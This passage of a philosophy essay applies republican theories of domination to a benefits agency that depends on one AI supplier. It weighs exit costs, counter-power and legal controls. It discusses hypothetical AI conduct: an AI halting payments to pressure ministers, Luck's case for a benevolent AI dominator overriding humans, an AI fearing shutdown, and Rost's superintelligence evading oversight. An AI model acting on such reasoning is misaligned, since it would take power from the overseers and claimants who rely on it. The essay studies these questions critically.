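In *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos 2021), an imaginary conversation, a student tells Pettit that republicans have no proper analysis of market exchange, and Pettit's character agrees. The real Pettit approved the text. Robert Taylor had already tried to provide such an analysis.

Most neo-republicans want to restrain the powerful through votes, courts and rights of appeal. In *Exit Left*, Taylor (2017) argues that the best protection is the ability to choose among many partners or providers and to leave any of them. Taylor reworks an example in which a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet. If many firms offered to look after keys, the drinker could drop any firm that did it badly, and would hardly need to give instructions or complain. The threat of leaving can also work when nobody leaves, because a husband who knows that his wife could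 afford to go has a reason to listen to her.

*Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor 2013) compares taking a job with ordering the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The diner submits to the chef's discretion without being dominated, because the diner expects to enjoy the meal, custom limits what the chef may serve, and the diner could eat elsewhere. The agency was in a similar position when it first gave work to the AI and still had all its clerks. It is now closer to another of the article's examples, taken from Richard Dagger, in which one person's apples are the only food available.

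Taylor accepts that exit restrains power only when the law allows it, the person leaving can afford it, and it costs the potential abuser something. The law may well allow the agency to leave, but it is doubtful that the other two conditions hold. If the agency left, a maker with revenue of $2 billion a month would lose less than a thousandth of it.

A right to leave can also help the less dependent party. Taylor notes that a right to divorce that comes without money or shelter might favour an abusive husband, who could threaten to leave his wife penniless at a moment's notice. Similarly, a contract that lets either side withdraw at 30 days' notice can favour the AI's maker, even though it may look fair because both sides have the same right. The maker can find other customers, but the agency cannot find another AI in 30 days.

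Those who leave first may weaken those who stay, a worry Taylor takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. When well-off parents take their children out of a failing state school, the remaining families lose their most effective allies. Taylor infers that as leaving gets easier, the most vulnerable people at first become less secure, and become more secure only when it is easy enough for them to leave too. If a rich tax authority used the same AI as the benefits agency and then switched to another, the benefits agency would have to argue with the AI's maker on its own.

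Taylor's remedy is to give vulnerable people the means to leave, such as relocation vouchers or an unconditional basic income. Pettit also favours a basic income, so that workers can walk out on a bad employer. But in the agency's case, the AI pays the income. A worker who wants to get away from a bully, or a wife who wants to leave a violent husband, must first consider whether the payments will arrive. The AI's ability to stop benefits therefore gives it some power over whether people can leave anyone else.

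Claimants cannot use the exit that matters most, switching to another AI, because only the agency can do that. Taylor thinks exit is not enough for some dependants, such as children and frail elderly people with nowhere else to go, and that the state may need to supervise their care or give them a say in it. Claimants seem to belong in this group.

The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh objects more broadly that the costs of searching and moving keep workers in bad jobs, so they need a say in decisions at work. Taylor replies that officials or unions with the power to enforce such a say could become masters themselves, and he wants it to remain an exception. But he grants that it may have been the best protection in Butte, Montana, where one copper company dominated the labour market, if creating real competition was not feasible. The agency is more like a worker in Butte than a diner on a street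 full of restaurants. Taylor's theory therefore explains how the agency could have avoided dependence better than it explains how the agency could escape it.

### When the alternatives share a fault

Having many suppliers may not help if they are all alike in the respect that matters. Taylor describes hospitals that agree on nurses' pay, which they call "wage standardization", so a nurse can leave any one of them but will find the same wage at the next. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* makes a broader claim, similar to the labour republicans', that capitalists dominate workers even though they appear not to.

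AI companies could end up in the hospitals' position without agreeing on anything. They might all reserve the right to stop service at will, run their models in the same data centres, or be subject to orders from the same government. An agency could then spend $123 million on leaving one of them without becoming any freer.

Taylor could answer that competition will solve this problem, because if customers want a provider that cannot abandon them, some company will win their business by offering an enforceable promise to keep serving them. That is plausible while customers are still choosing a provider, but less so once they depend on one, because they can no longer credibly threaten to leave. A company also cannot promise that its government will never order it to stop serving them.

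It therefore helps to separate dependence on one model from dependence on its maker, and both from dependence on AI in general. The table assumes that switching to another model from the same maker would take three days, and that the old service stops without warning.

| What the agency cannot do without | Its way out | Time needed | Payments missed | Who gains power from this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
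| One model | Another model from the same maker | Three days | 180,000 | The model, if it is an agent |
| One maker | Another maker's AI | Nine months | 16.2 million | The maker, and any government that can stop it |
| AI of any kind | A rebuilt human workforce | Three years | Up to 64.8 million | Anyone able to stop every supplier |

In Anthropic's June 2026 shutdown, customers who could fall back on its other models depended more on Anthropic than on either disabled model. Dependence on AI in general is deeper than dependence on a model or its maker, but it may give no single company any power. If the agency could choose among ten unconnected suppliers and switch within a day, each supplier would know that refusing service would achieve nothing. The agency could then have no master even if it couldn't work without AI, unless the suppliers acted together or a government stopped them all.

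The estimate of nine months also assumes that no other customer is leaving at the same time. If the maker closed down, all its customers would need a replacement at once. Suppose 20 agencies of the same size depend on it, and the remaining suppliers can take on two of them every nine months. The first two would be running again after nine months, but the ninth would wait 45 months. It could rebuild its human workforce sooner, in three years, if it could find enough clerks while 11 other agencies were also hiring. The nine-month estimate may therefore be badly wrong for the emergency an agency most needs to plan for.

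### Switching in practice

Cloud computing, the rented computing power and software on which many AI services run, gives some idea of how often customers leave. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished its cloud market investigation in July 2025 and found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. That figure alone doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay, but the authority also found obstacles to switching, including technical differences between providers and fees for moving data out.

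The comparison with AI is imperfect. Many AI models take instructions in ordinary language, which should make them easier to swap. But an agency may have fitted its forms, checks and staff training to one model's behavior, and a new model could fail in ways the staff haven't learned to spot.

European law has begun to make leaving easier. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud and similar services leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. From January 2027, the provider may not charge for the switch. If the Act covered the benefits agency's AI, two months' notice and a seven-month move would add up to the nine months the agency needs, and it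 could ask for longer.

Such a law moves a departing customer out of the first column of exit costs above, because the provider can no longer respond to a request to leave by stopping work. That removes much of the maker's power to punish an agency for looking elsewhere. But these switching rules don't oblige a provider to keep serving a customer who wants to stay, which is what the claimants most need.

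### Signs of domination

An agency can depend heavily on a supplier and still deal with it as an equal. Lovett's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, suggests a simple test for this. Good protection makes people who might do harm "ignorable", so the test is whether officials can ignore what the AI's maker would like.

Some evidence of dependence would appear in the agency's paperwork. Its estimate of the time needed to switch might grow every year, or only the present supplier might respond to an invitation to bid. Signs of deference would be more worrying, such as officials showing the maker draft policies that have nothing to do with the contract, or accepting a price rise without asking why.

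Deference can be hard to distinguish from ordinary goodwill, since a reliable supplier earns some patience. Comparing how the agency treats the AI with how it treats suppliers it could easily replace helps. If the agency fines its cleaning contractor for every missed shift but waives the penalties when the AI pays claimants late, it is probably showing deference rather than goodwill.

Taylor points out that when everyone knows customers can leave, a provider may fix problems before anyone objects. But a frightened agency won't object either, so a lack of complaints could mean either thing. To tell which, an observer would have to see whether the maker changes its service or the agency changes its plans when the two disagree.

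The officials may be poor judges of their own dependence. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, Pettit's character says that societies differ in how much vulnerability their members are used to, and so in what they regard as reasonable fear. Officials who have worked with one AI for ten years may see checking with its maker as good manners. Someone who joins them from an agency that can change suppliers might be the first to ask why they do it.

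## Whether domination by a benevolent AI may be worth accepting

Suppose all five premises are true of the benefits AI, so that the AI, its maker or both dominate the claimants. The claimants still get their money on time. Someone with two children and rent due on Friday might reasonably accept domination if the alternative were not getting paid. So even if the republican argument succeeds, what anyone should do about it depends on how bad domination is compared with the alternatives.

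### Sparrow's call to stop

Sparrow thinks the prospect of domination is bad enough to justify halting any research that might lead to superintelligence. People who believe that such research endangers humanity might be expected to treat it like work on chemical or biological weapons, which international law prohibits. Most of them instead assume that somebody will build a superintelligence anyway, or that the benefits justify the risk, and try to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that even a friendly superintelligence would cost people their freedom, so the benefits would have to be spectacular. Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes do well to agree to become an AI's pets, but insists that they should see this as a threat rather than a promise.

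Luck illustrates this argument with the decision to board a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was to survive a hijacking after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without working out the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life under a friendly superintelligence would be bad, nobody needs to estimate how likely an unfriendly one is.

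The comparison assumes that the passengers can safely stay at home. Someone fleeing a besieged city might board the plane despite the hijackers. The benefits agency is now in a similar position because it has let most of its clerks go. Sparrow's advice would have suited the agency much better when it was deciding whether to buy the AI, because it could then have refused without leaving anyone unpaid.

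### Optimal freedom

To show why people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, Luck imagines two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people invent technologies that transform humanity, and people become decadent despite the AI's efforts. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck judges the second future better, even though its AI dominates people.

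Optimal freedom is therefore the most freedom people can have while a good dominator can still step in for the right reasons. Such a dominator would weigh the harm it could prevent against the freedom it would take away. In Luck's example, the dominator would be wrong to stop a parent who scolded a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who was burning the child with a cigarette.

The two futures give a good reason to want something that can restrain humanity, but it is less clear that humanity needs a master. Republicans accept laws that stop people attacking their neighbours, as long as citizens control those laws. Before they became decadent, people could have told the AI to block any war of aggression, much as the drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet. Luck could reply that the decadent generation would either cancel the instruction or, if it couldn't, live under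 a power it did not control. This seems right, so republicans who want reliable protection for the aliens may have to accept some domination of humans.

The example gives much less support to letting an AI withhold a service. Luck's AI stops the attackers themselves. If the benefits AI halted payments to keep its government from starting a war, it would pressure ministers by withholding 1.8 million payments a month, many of them owed to people who opposed the war. An AI that refused only to help plan the attack would not harm the claimants. Optimal freedom is therefore a better argument for letting an AI refuse wrongful tasks than for letting it stop all its other work.

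Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

### Parents, children and competent adults

Luck turns to parenting for a more ordinary case of acceptable domination. Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that nobody can bring up a child well without dominating the child to some extent. Young children cannot control the power adults have over them or agree to rules for its use, so Gheaus adopts an older definition, on which adults dominate a child when they could use their power against the child's interests with impunity. Parents need some power of this kind because they make countless decisions at short notice, and because constant monitoring would destroy the intimacy children need. Republicans should therefore try to minimize the domination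 of children and regret what remains.

Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses parenting only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Defending the benefits AI would take more than that, and Gheaus's reasons apply poorly to competent adults, who can decide whether to accept help and what to do with it. Luck mentions the possible argument that humans are too immature to govern themselves, but doesn't make it. Superior intelligence alone would not justify domination, since an accountant may understand a client's finances far better than the client does without gaining any right to overrule them.

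Claimants also do not need intimacy with the software that processes their claims, so auditors could inspect it every day without spoiling a close relationship. The AI's power over claimants grew as the agency lost its clerks, whereas parents should give up control as their child grows more capable.

Gheaus does not think power is justified whenever the weaker party benefits from it. Even very bad parents are better for a child than no carers, but this does not justify powers that children's interests don't require, such as a Roman father's power of life and death. By the same reasoning, the claimants' need for the AI does not show that the AI or its maker needs the power to abandon them.

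Gheaus's main remedy is to end parents' monopoly of care. Every child would have lasting relationships with other adults, such as day-care workers or secular godparents, and parents could exclude these adults only for the child's sake. A child treated badly at home could then turn to somebody familiar. Luck cites Gheaus's argument in defence of a benevolent dominator, but it largely supports making sure that nobody depends on a single dominator.

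Adults, unlike young children, can agree to be dependent. Gheaus, in *Republican Families?*, suggests that adults who had good alternatives and still chose a dependent position should perhaps take responsibility for it. This may be fair to the agency's managers, who chose to reduce their staff, but it would be unfair to the claimants, who had no part in that decision.

### Care and the power to harm

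In *Pettit's civic republicanism and male domination* (2008), the feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman raises a broader objection to the republican suspicion of dependence. She points out that anyone able to help a person up the stairs is also able to throw that person down them. Trying to eliminate every power to harm would eliminate a great deal of care too. In a passage that Gheaus quotes, Friedman adds that good carers need a power that is "diverse and adaptable" because they must be able to deal with situations nobody predicted.

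The same is true of the benefits AI. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because of a stay in hospital. A rigid program would reject the claim. An AI with enough judgement to recognise the good excuse would also be able to invent a plausible reason for rejecting a valid claim. The agency could make the AI easier to control by taking away its discretion, but some claimants would then lose money they ought to have.

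O'Shea replies to Friedman that republicans object to arbitrary power, not to dependence itself, and that carers can often give up that power while keeping their ability to help. One example is a crisis card, on which a patient who may have psychotic episodes records an agreement with the care team about when staff will and won't interfere. The staff can still act in an emergency, but on terms the patient has helped to set.

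Sometimes valuable care cannot be separated from arbitrary power. In those cases, O'Shea would count keeping some people from being at the mercy of others as a major advantage of a policy, but does not think republicans must accept "any price in human health" for it. Preventing domination also takes time. Stephen Latham, a critic whom O'Shea quotes, jokes in the manner of Oscar Wilde that non-domination "will take a lot of evenings", and asks whether people might prefer a competent government that simply gives them the health they need. O'Shea replies that many remedies, such as giving patients a wider choice of services, require few meetings.

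This weighing is possible only if non-domination is one good among several. Gheaus considers the alternative, that it is a strict constraint which no benefit can override, and finds this hard to accept because it would require sacrificing children's close relationships with their parents. Such a constraint is no easier to accept in the agency's case, because officials would have to free the claimants from the AI even though doing so would leave 1.8 million of them unpaid in the first month.

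Those claimants would not be free for long. They would soon need a landlord's patience, a relative's loan or a charity's help, and would have reason to avoid offending any of them. Pettit's welfare laws are meant partly to prevent such dependence, so even a republican who cared only about reducing domination would have to count the masters that claimants would acquire by losing the AI. The AI may also have removed some masters when it arrived, if a clerk with a grudge could once have delayed a file. Luck quotes Pettit's 1997 remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republican state he described. Luck admits the remark may be only rhetorical, but a machine without grudges would have some advantages over a clerk.

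### Kolodny's complaint about inferiority

Someone may share the republican dislike of masters but think, as Kolodny does, that the real problem is ranking as another person's inferior. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny calls such complaints "claims against inferiority". Kolodny expressly counts the power to withhold goods among the powers that can put one person above another, so this complaint doesn't require a power to interfere and would avoid the dispute over premise 1.

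On this view only natural persons can be superiors, so the claimants could not make the complaint against the AI or the company. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a person is the equal or the inferior of Indonesia or Procter and Gamble. But the claimants could make the complaint against the company's directors, just as a slave can be inferior to each member of the family that jointly owns the slave.

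Pettit describes a fuller version of the view from Kolodny's 2023 book. There, greater power subordinates people only when it affects how the parties think and behave, either because the stronger party uses or welcomes it or because the weaker party responds with fear or gratitude. Greater power is also less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. On this version, goodwill can solve the problem. If the directors regretted their power and never used it, and the claimants stopped worrying about them, nobody would be subordinate.

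Pettit objects that this makes too weak a case for changing the law, since a Nora whose Torvald was kind would have little need of a new marriage law. He also finds the view moralistic, because if the weak can end their subordination by being defiant, they are partly to blame when they stay submissive. A claimants' association that softened its report for fear of losing the payments would then share the blame for its members' low standing, which seems harsh on people worried about their rent.

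Kolodny could answer that defiance is sometimes too dangerous to expect of anyone. The objection is also weaker against the workplace paper, where Kolodny writes that inferiority can consist in an asymmetry of power. Nora would then seem to rank below Torvald whatever he felt about it, and she would have a good case for a new law after all.

Kolodny's view also helps us judge threats to withhold service. In one of the workplace examples, a boss who has good enough business reasons either to fire or to keep an employee threatens to fire him unless he washes the boss's car. Firing him would not have wronged him, but the threat does, and Kolodny traces such wrongs to claims against inferiority. Similarly, the AI's maker might be entitled to let its contract with the agency end, but its directors would wrong people if they offered to renew it in return for ministers dropping an unrelated investigation.

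### What the agency should do

If the agency refused the AI today, 16.2 million payments would be missed before another supplier was ready. Keeping the AI would lead to 1,620 missed payments a year on the earlier estimate, so it would take 10,000 years to reach the same total. The agency therefore cannot justify an immediate refusal as a way of protecting payments. It would have to value non-domination for its own sake, and a new supplier with the same unchecked power would not end the domination.

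The table applies each view to the agency, which none of these philosophers discusses.

| View | Keep using the AI for now? | What should change? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-domination as a strict constraint | No | The agency must end the AI's power at once |
| Sparrow | Probably, since refusal comes too late to be harmless | Other agencies should avoid the same dependence |
| Luck | Yes, if it is the right kind of dominator | Perhaps nothing |
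| Gheaus | Yes | The agency should end the AI's monopoly |
| O'Shea | Yes | Claimants should get ways to challenge and control the power, at a reasonable price |
| Kolodny | Yes | The maker's directors should not use the power to place themselves above others |
| Pettit | Yes, while the state prepares protection | The law should stop anyone from withdrawing the service at will |

Apart from the strict constraint, the views differ less over whether to keep the AI this month than over how much to spend on reducing its power afterwards. Suppose effective protection cost $120 million a year. Spread over 24 million payments, that is $5 a payment, or $60 a year for a claimant paid monthly. Luck might see no reason to spend this on protection from an AI that really was the right kind of dominator. Pettit would want the protection however well the AI behaved, and O'Shea would compare it with what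 else the money could do for claimants' health. A claimant who would rather have the $60 could agree with Pettit about what freedom is but value it less.

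## Power held in return by institutions

An agency that cannot stop using its AI may still be able to penalize whoever decides to withdraw the service. In *Republicanism*, Pettit distinguishes two strategies against domination. Under reciprocal power, people gain enough resources to defend themselves against interference, or at least to punish it. Under constitutional provision, an authority such as an elected government takes away everyone's power to interfere at will, while its own power remains under the control of the people it protects. Workers who fear unfair dismissal use the first strategy when their union threatens to strike, and the second when they rely on a law against such dismissals. *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit 1996) uses "antipower" for what people gain as others lose the power to interfere with them at will.

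Pettit prefers constitutional provision, in which the law protects people, to leaving them to defend themselves. Some people are stronger than others, so if they all have to defend themselves, the strongest may go on dominating the rest, and everyone has a reason to keep arming. Carrying out a threat also means interfering with somebody. But the benefits agency may not be able to count on the law, because a government that needs the same AI may be afraid to legislate. The agency is also better able to defend itself than a lone worker, since it has a budget, records that the AI needs, and ministers who can propose laws.

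### Emerson's rule

The power an institution holds in return depends on what the other side needs from it. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argues that one party depends on another more when it cares more about a goal that the other can help or hinder, and less when it could readily reach that goal elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which Emerson writes as Pab = Dba. Dependence usually runs both ways, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A.

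Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. This power shows only when A demands something that B would rather not do, but it exists the rest of the time as a potential. An AI that never made an unwelcome demand could therefore have a great deal of power that nobody had ever observed. This is close to premise 2, except that Emerson passes no judgement on such power, which mothers, lovers and friendly nations also have.

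Money can serve as a rough measure of dependence, though Emerson gives no unit for it. On the earlier estimates, a sudden stop in service would cost the agency and its claimants $1,905 million. The maker would lose $1.9 million a month in fees, or $17.1 million over the nine months the agency needs to switch. By this measure, the agency depends on the maker about 111 times as much as the maker depends on the agency.

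There are four ways to reduce such an imbalance. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger one provides, or find it somewhere else. The stronger party can come to want more of what the weaker one provides, or lose its other sources of it. Emerson illustrates these with two children who are each other's only playmate and so take turns. When a third child moves in and befriends only one of them, the one with two playmates slowly comes to dominate the other, though nobody planned it. The agency may have been in the position of the child left behind. If it was one of the maker's first customers, it once had power over the company and lost it as the company found other customers.

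The agency can hardly become less concerned about getting its claimants' rent paid, but it might need less work from the AI if parliament replaced a complicated benefit with a flat payment. To look elsewhere, it would need a second supplier or standby capacity. Emerson suggests giving the stronger party status to make it want more, because prestige is easy to give and many recipients value it highly. A maker proud of being known as the company behind the nation's benefits would have something to lose by stopping them. The last method, taking away the stronger party's alternatives, usually requires its other customers to cooperate.

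Emerson also describes how people who must meet a powerful party's demands may change their values until complying no longer hurts. This can feel like relief, but it leaves the other party's power unchanged. If the AI's maker objected to the profiling of claimants, and the agency's officials gradually came to agree, they would stop noticing that they had no choice, but they would be just as exposed to the maker's next demand.

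### What institutions could hold back

An institution might have some control over money, permission, electricity, information, legal claims or the AI itself. The table uses Emerson's question to show, for each of these, what the other side needs and what denying it would do to the agency.

| What it could use | Does it reach the model or the maker? | Would using it fully hurt the agency more? | A use that could leave the payments running |
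|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The maker | Yes, if the maker responds by stopping work | Deducting a penalty for each late payment |
| Permission to operate | Both | Yes, because the payments would stop | Barring the maker from taking on new customers |
| Computing power and energy | Both | Yes, because the model could not run | Limiting what the maker can use to train new models |
| Data | Both | Yes, because the AI could not assess claims | Keeping claimants' records out of the maker's training data |
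| Legal liability | The maker | Probably not, unless the maker leaves or goes bankrupt | Making the maker compensate claimants |
| Authority to retrain or shut down | The model directly, the maker through its product | Yes for a shutdown; not for retraining that works | Retraining a copy while the existing AI carries on |

The agency controls only its payments and its data. A legislature or regulator would have to revoke the maker's permission to operate, a court would have to hold it liable, and a cloud company or government would have to cut off its computing power. If the agency's director threatens to have the maker banned, the director is therefore predicting what other people will do, and the maker may know those people better than the director does.

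Most of these powers act on the maker. A model owns nothing, so a fine would influence it only if it cared what happened to the company. This limit matters less if the AI withholds service against its maker's wishes, because the maker would already want to get it working again, but for the same reason the agency's power over the maker would add very little. The agency needs someone to repair or replace the AI quickly, and the threat of a penalty may not make a willing company any faster.

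More basically, shutdown cannot restore service. Legal authority to switch off an AI is useful when the system is doing damage, for instance by paying money to the wrong people. If the system has stopped work, switching it off would not restart payments, even if the maker had publicly promised that its models would accept shutdown. An AI that dreaded being switched off might keep working to avoid it, but the agency would be relying on a fear it could not easily verify.

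The most useful powers, then, are those that penalize the maker while the AI keeps paying claimants, such as a ban on new customers or an order to compensate claimants for late payments. The maker could still respond to either measure by withdrawing its service, so their usefulness depends on what would happen after that.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Suppose the maker raises its price from $1 to $10 a payment, and the agency threatens to end the contract. Ending it at once would leave 1.8 million payments unmade in the first month and cost $1,905 million in all, most of which would fall on the claimants. Giving in would cost an extra $17.1 million a month, so the agency could pay the higher price for more than nine years before the extra cost equalled the cost of leaving. Unless it acts in anger or miscalculates, the agency will pay, so the maker can ignore the threat.

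The result changes if the maker must keep providing the service, at the new price, until a replacement is ready. Leaving then costs the agency $123 million, but after the switch it would no longer pay the increase of $17.1 million a month, so it would recover that cost in a little over seven months. This gives the maker good reason to believe the agency's threat to leave, even though the officials are no more determined than before.

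An agency might also try to make its threat believable by giving up the power to change its mind. Parliament could pass a law that ended the contract automatically if the price doubled. A maker that understood the law would probably not raise the price that far. But it might still do so if its costs doubled, or if its directors expected parliament to repeal the law quickly. Ministers would then have to choose between backing down and leaving 1.8 million claimants, who had no part in the threat, without money.

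Compensation is a better candidate for an automatic rule. If a late payment costs a claimant $100, as assumed earlier, and the maker had to pay that amount for each of the 16.2 million payments missed after a sudden stop, it would owe claimants $1,620 million. With lost fees included, stopping would cost the maker about $1,637 million. The uncompensated losses of the agency and claimants would fall from $1,905 million to $285 million. On this rough measure, the maker would lose more from a withdrawal than the agency would.

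Money that arrives after a long court case does not prevent an eviction, so the claimants would be worse off than this sum implies. The example also shows why Pettit's two strategies are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The agency's best counter-threat is a claim for damages, which is only as strong as the courts that enforce it. Without them, the agency could only threaten to withhold $1.9 million a month from a company that takes in $2 billion.

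### When customers act together

Twenty agencies of the same size would together pay the maker $38 million a month, still less than 2 per cent of its revenue, so a joint threat to leave would put little more pressure on the maker than one agency's threat. The joint threat might even be less believable, because if all 20 left at once, 36 million payments would be missed in the first month, and on the earlier assumption the remaining suppliers could take on only two agencies every nine months.

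Acting together also stops the maker from making an example of any one agency. If one agency refuses the price rise on its own, the maker can cut it off, losing $1.9 million a month, and show the other 19 what happens to customers who refuse. If they all then pay $10, the maker gains an extra $324.9 million a month from them, far more than it lost.

If all 20 refuse the higher price and will not settle separately, the maker has to accept the old price from everyone or cut everyone off. Cutting them all off would leave nobody in the group to intimidate, and would give 20 sets of ministers a reason to seek damages and restrict the maker's other business. The maker could still do it, but most companies would hesitate to enter a conflict with a large part of the public sector to raise a price.

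To hold power over the AI's maker in return, the agencies have to act as one. Emerson distinguishes a coalition, whose members deal with the other side as a single actor, from a network of parties who know one another. Twenty procurement officers who share information every month are still a network if each negotiates alone. A joint purchasing body with a single contract would be closer to a coalition, because the maker would have no separate agency contracts to cancel.

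The members a coalition most needs are often the most likely to leave it. Emerson points out that people whom a group values highly tend to be valued by other groups too, so they depend on it least. Among the 20 agencies, such a member might be a rich tax authority that has already half installed another AI. Its continued refusal would worry the maker more than any other agency's, but it could also get the best private deal. Emerson's theory suggests that the other agencies should give it status to keep it, perhaps by letting it chair the purchasing body. They might do better to give it the final say on the contract's technical terms, which it would actually care about.

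A coalition can also decide which demands are acceptable. Emerson gives the example of a university dean who tells a lecturer to hand in grades on time. The order has authority because the other lecturers support the dean. If the dean threatened to penalize the lecturer for not polishing the dean's car, the same colleagues would take the lecturer's side. Customers of an indispensable AI could similarly accept that its maker can insist on prompt payment or refuse fraudulent work, but agree to resist together if the maker told one of them to drop an investigation.

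A purchasing body strong enough to discipline the maker could also bully a small member, or demand that the maker stop serving an agency that refused to join. Simpson would find this danger familiar, since citizens who can resist a government can also turn on one another. Lovett and Pettit would answer that it matters what the members expect one another to support. If everyone knows that the body will help resist an unfair withdrawal of service but won't help punish outsiders, it is a latent team only for resisting such withdrawals. Its founding rules would have to make this clear, and someone would have to enforce them, so the agencies would need a modest constitutional arrangement among themselves.

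### Two matched gunslingers

Even a perfect balance of power might not make anyone free. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae discusses a case invented by the philosopher Andreas Schmidt. In a Wild West town, everyone is an excellent shot, whoever fires first will almost certainly kill the other person, and nobody avenges or prosecutes a killing. The inhabitants have equal power, yet each can kill another at will. Schmidt concludes that they dominate one another, and repeats in a later article about prisoners that equal power "does not guarantee good republican control".

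According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett, a prominent republican, once held that domination requires unequal power but dropped the condition because of Schmidt's examples. Emerson had made a related point about power in general. When two people depend on each other equally, each can have profound control over the other, even if neither appears to be in charge.

MacRae thinks the condition should stay. In the gunslingers' town nobody ranks below anybody else, so it makes little sense to describe the inhabitants as subjugated, or as having masters whom they must flatter. Yet subjugation and having to flatter a master seem central to what is wrong with a kindly slaveowner or a decent husband in a patriarchal society. If domination can exist without them, MacRae argues, the concept no longer identifies the wrong that republicans set out to explain, and it is harder to maintain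 that domination is always objectionable in itself. MacRae's claim is that adopting the wider concept would force republicans to give up much more than they have realized, not that the concept is incoherent.

Pettit's own wording gives Schmidt some support, however. Pettit's definition of domination mentions power to interfere at will, which the gunslingers have. In the 2012 version of his eyeball test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people pass if they can look others in the eye without a power of interference giving them reason for fear or deference. The gunslingers have good reason to fear one another, so they fail. MacRae says that equals can look one another in the eye, which is more plausible if the test is about rank than if it is about fear.

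Schmidt also uses mutual domination to argue that republicans can object to relationships that relational egalitarians, who think justice requires people to relate as equals, must accept. Bengtson (2022), in *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?*, replies that relational egalitarians can object to them too, because relating as equals requires, among other things, being free from domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to Bengtson the view that Schmidt's examples contain unequal power. This is plausible, since the two sides' power is equal only until one of them draws a weapon.

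An agency should probably look for a counter-threat that it can still carry out after the AI stops. Equal power does not protect the gunslingers, because a victim cannot shoot back. An agency that has lost its AI can still withhold its fees, sue and ask parliament for help, so the maker has to expect a response. Reciprocal power therefore protects the agency better than it protects the gunslingers, at least if the courts do not run on the same AI.

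Claimants would gain less than the agency from any such balance. Suppose the purchasing body and the maker were so well matched that each feared the other. If they fell out anyway, the maker would lose revenue, the agencies would lose a supplier, and claimants would miss 36 million payments in the first month. MacRae might say that neither side dominated the other, and Schmidt that each dominated the other. On either view, claimants would be subject to the power of both, with no power over either in return, and the agency would use their hardship as one of its arguments.

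### An override that cannot be used

A legal power to override an AI is not enough if institutions cannot use it in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligence that governs within constitutional limits. Human institutions may suspend, replace or dissolve its role, and must renew its mandate at fixed intervals. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in mental powers between rulers and ruled. Without it, people might not understand the system well enough to know when to overrule it, and the system might be clever enough to evade their control.

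Rost is writing about a ruler, whereas the benefits AI is only a supplier. It need not be cleverer than the agency's staff for their override to fail. They understand exactly how to end the contract, but the consequences would be too severe for them to do it. An institution can therefore lose practical control of an AI long before the AI outgrows human understanding.

Another part of Rost's argument fits the agency better. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, yet still have to answer to legislators who can judge its results and help to replace its leaders. Rost expects such checks to fail together under a superintelligence, because they all require people who can judge its work for themselves. The agency caused a similar failure by laying off its clerks. The same clerks could have spotted a wrong decision, questioned the AI's explanation of it, and made payments while managers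 argued with the AI's maker. The agency kept all its formal rights, but each layoff weakened all three checks.

Rost also gives a real example of a collective power that was weaker than it looked. National parliaments in the European Union can together force the European Commission to review a proposed law they think should be left to individual countries. Twelve of them did so in 2012 over a regulation on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew the proposal. But the rules allowed the Commission to keep it, and the Commission said its reason for withdrawing was lack of support among governments. A group of agencies with a right to be consulted on price rises would be in much the same position, because it might win, but only when the maker had another reason to give way.

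Rost doubts that better institutions would be enough to prevent domination by a superintelligence, because its power would come from the gap in ability itself. Republicans would need a new account of what it means to control an agent that outperforms humans at everything. The benefits agency has an easier problem, because its weakness comes largely from a lack of staff and alternatives, which money and time can supply.

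Even a well-drafted power may achieve little while the agency still depends on the AI. Rost describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus dealt with his emergency in sixteen days and resigned. Rome could enforce the limit because dictators lived among people who could punish them for staying on. Parliament could likewise make the agency's AI contract expire every two years unless ministers renewed it. But ministers who expected 1.8 million missed payments the day after it expired would renew it without any pressure from the maker.

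## Published rules for AI behaviour as a form of law

If the maker withdraws the AI, the benefits agency can do little to punish it without hurting claimants. A binding rule against withdrawing the AI at will would protect them better, and is an example of what Pettit calls constitutional provision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already publish behaviour specifications, which state how each company intends its models to behave. If such a document limited the power to stop payments the way a good law limits an official's power, claimants would no longer have to rely on anybody's kindness.

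### Laws and masters

Republicans have to explain why the law isn't just another master, since every law restricts somebody. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes noted that Lucca had "libertas" written on its turrets, but argued that its citizens were no freer from the state's demands than the sultan's subjects in Constantinople. James Harrington replied in *Oceana* (1656) that the sultan's highest official kept his head only as long as the sultan pleased, while the humblest citizen of Lucca could lose life or land only by law. He added that private citizens had framed those laws to protect one another's liberty.

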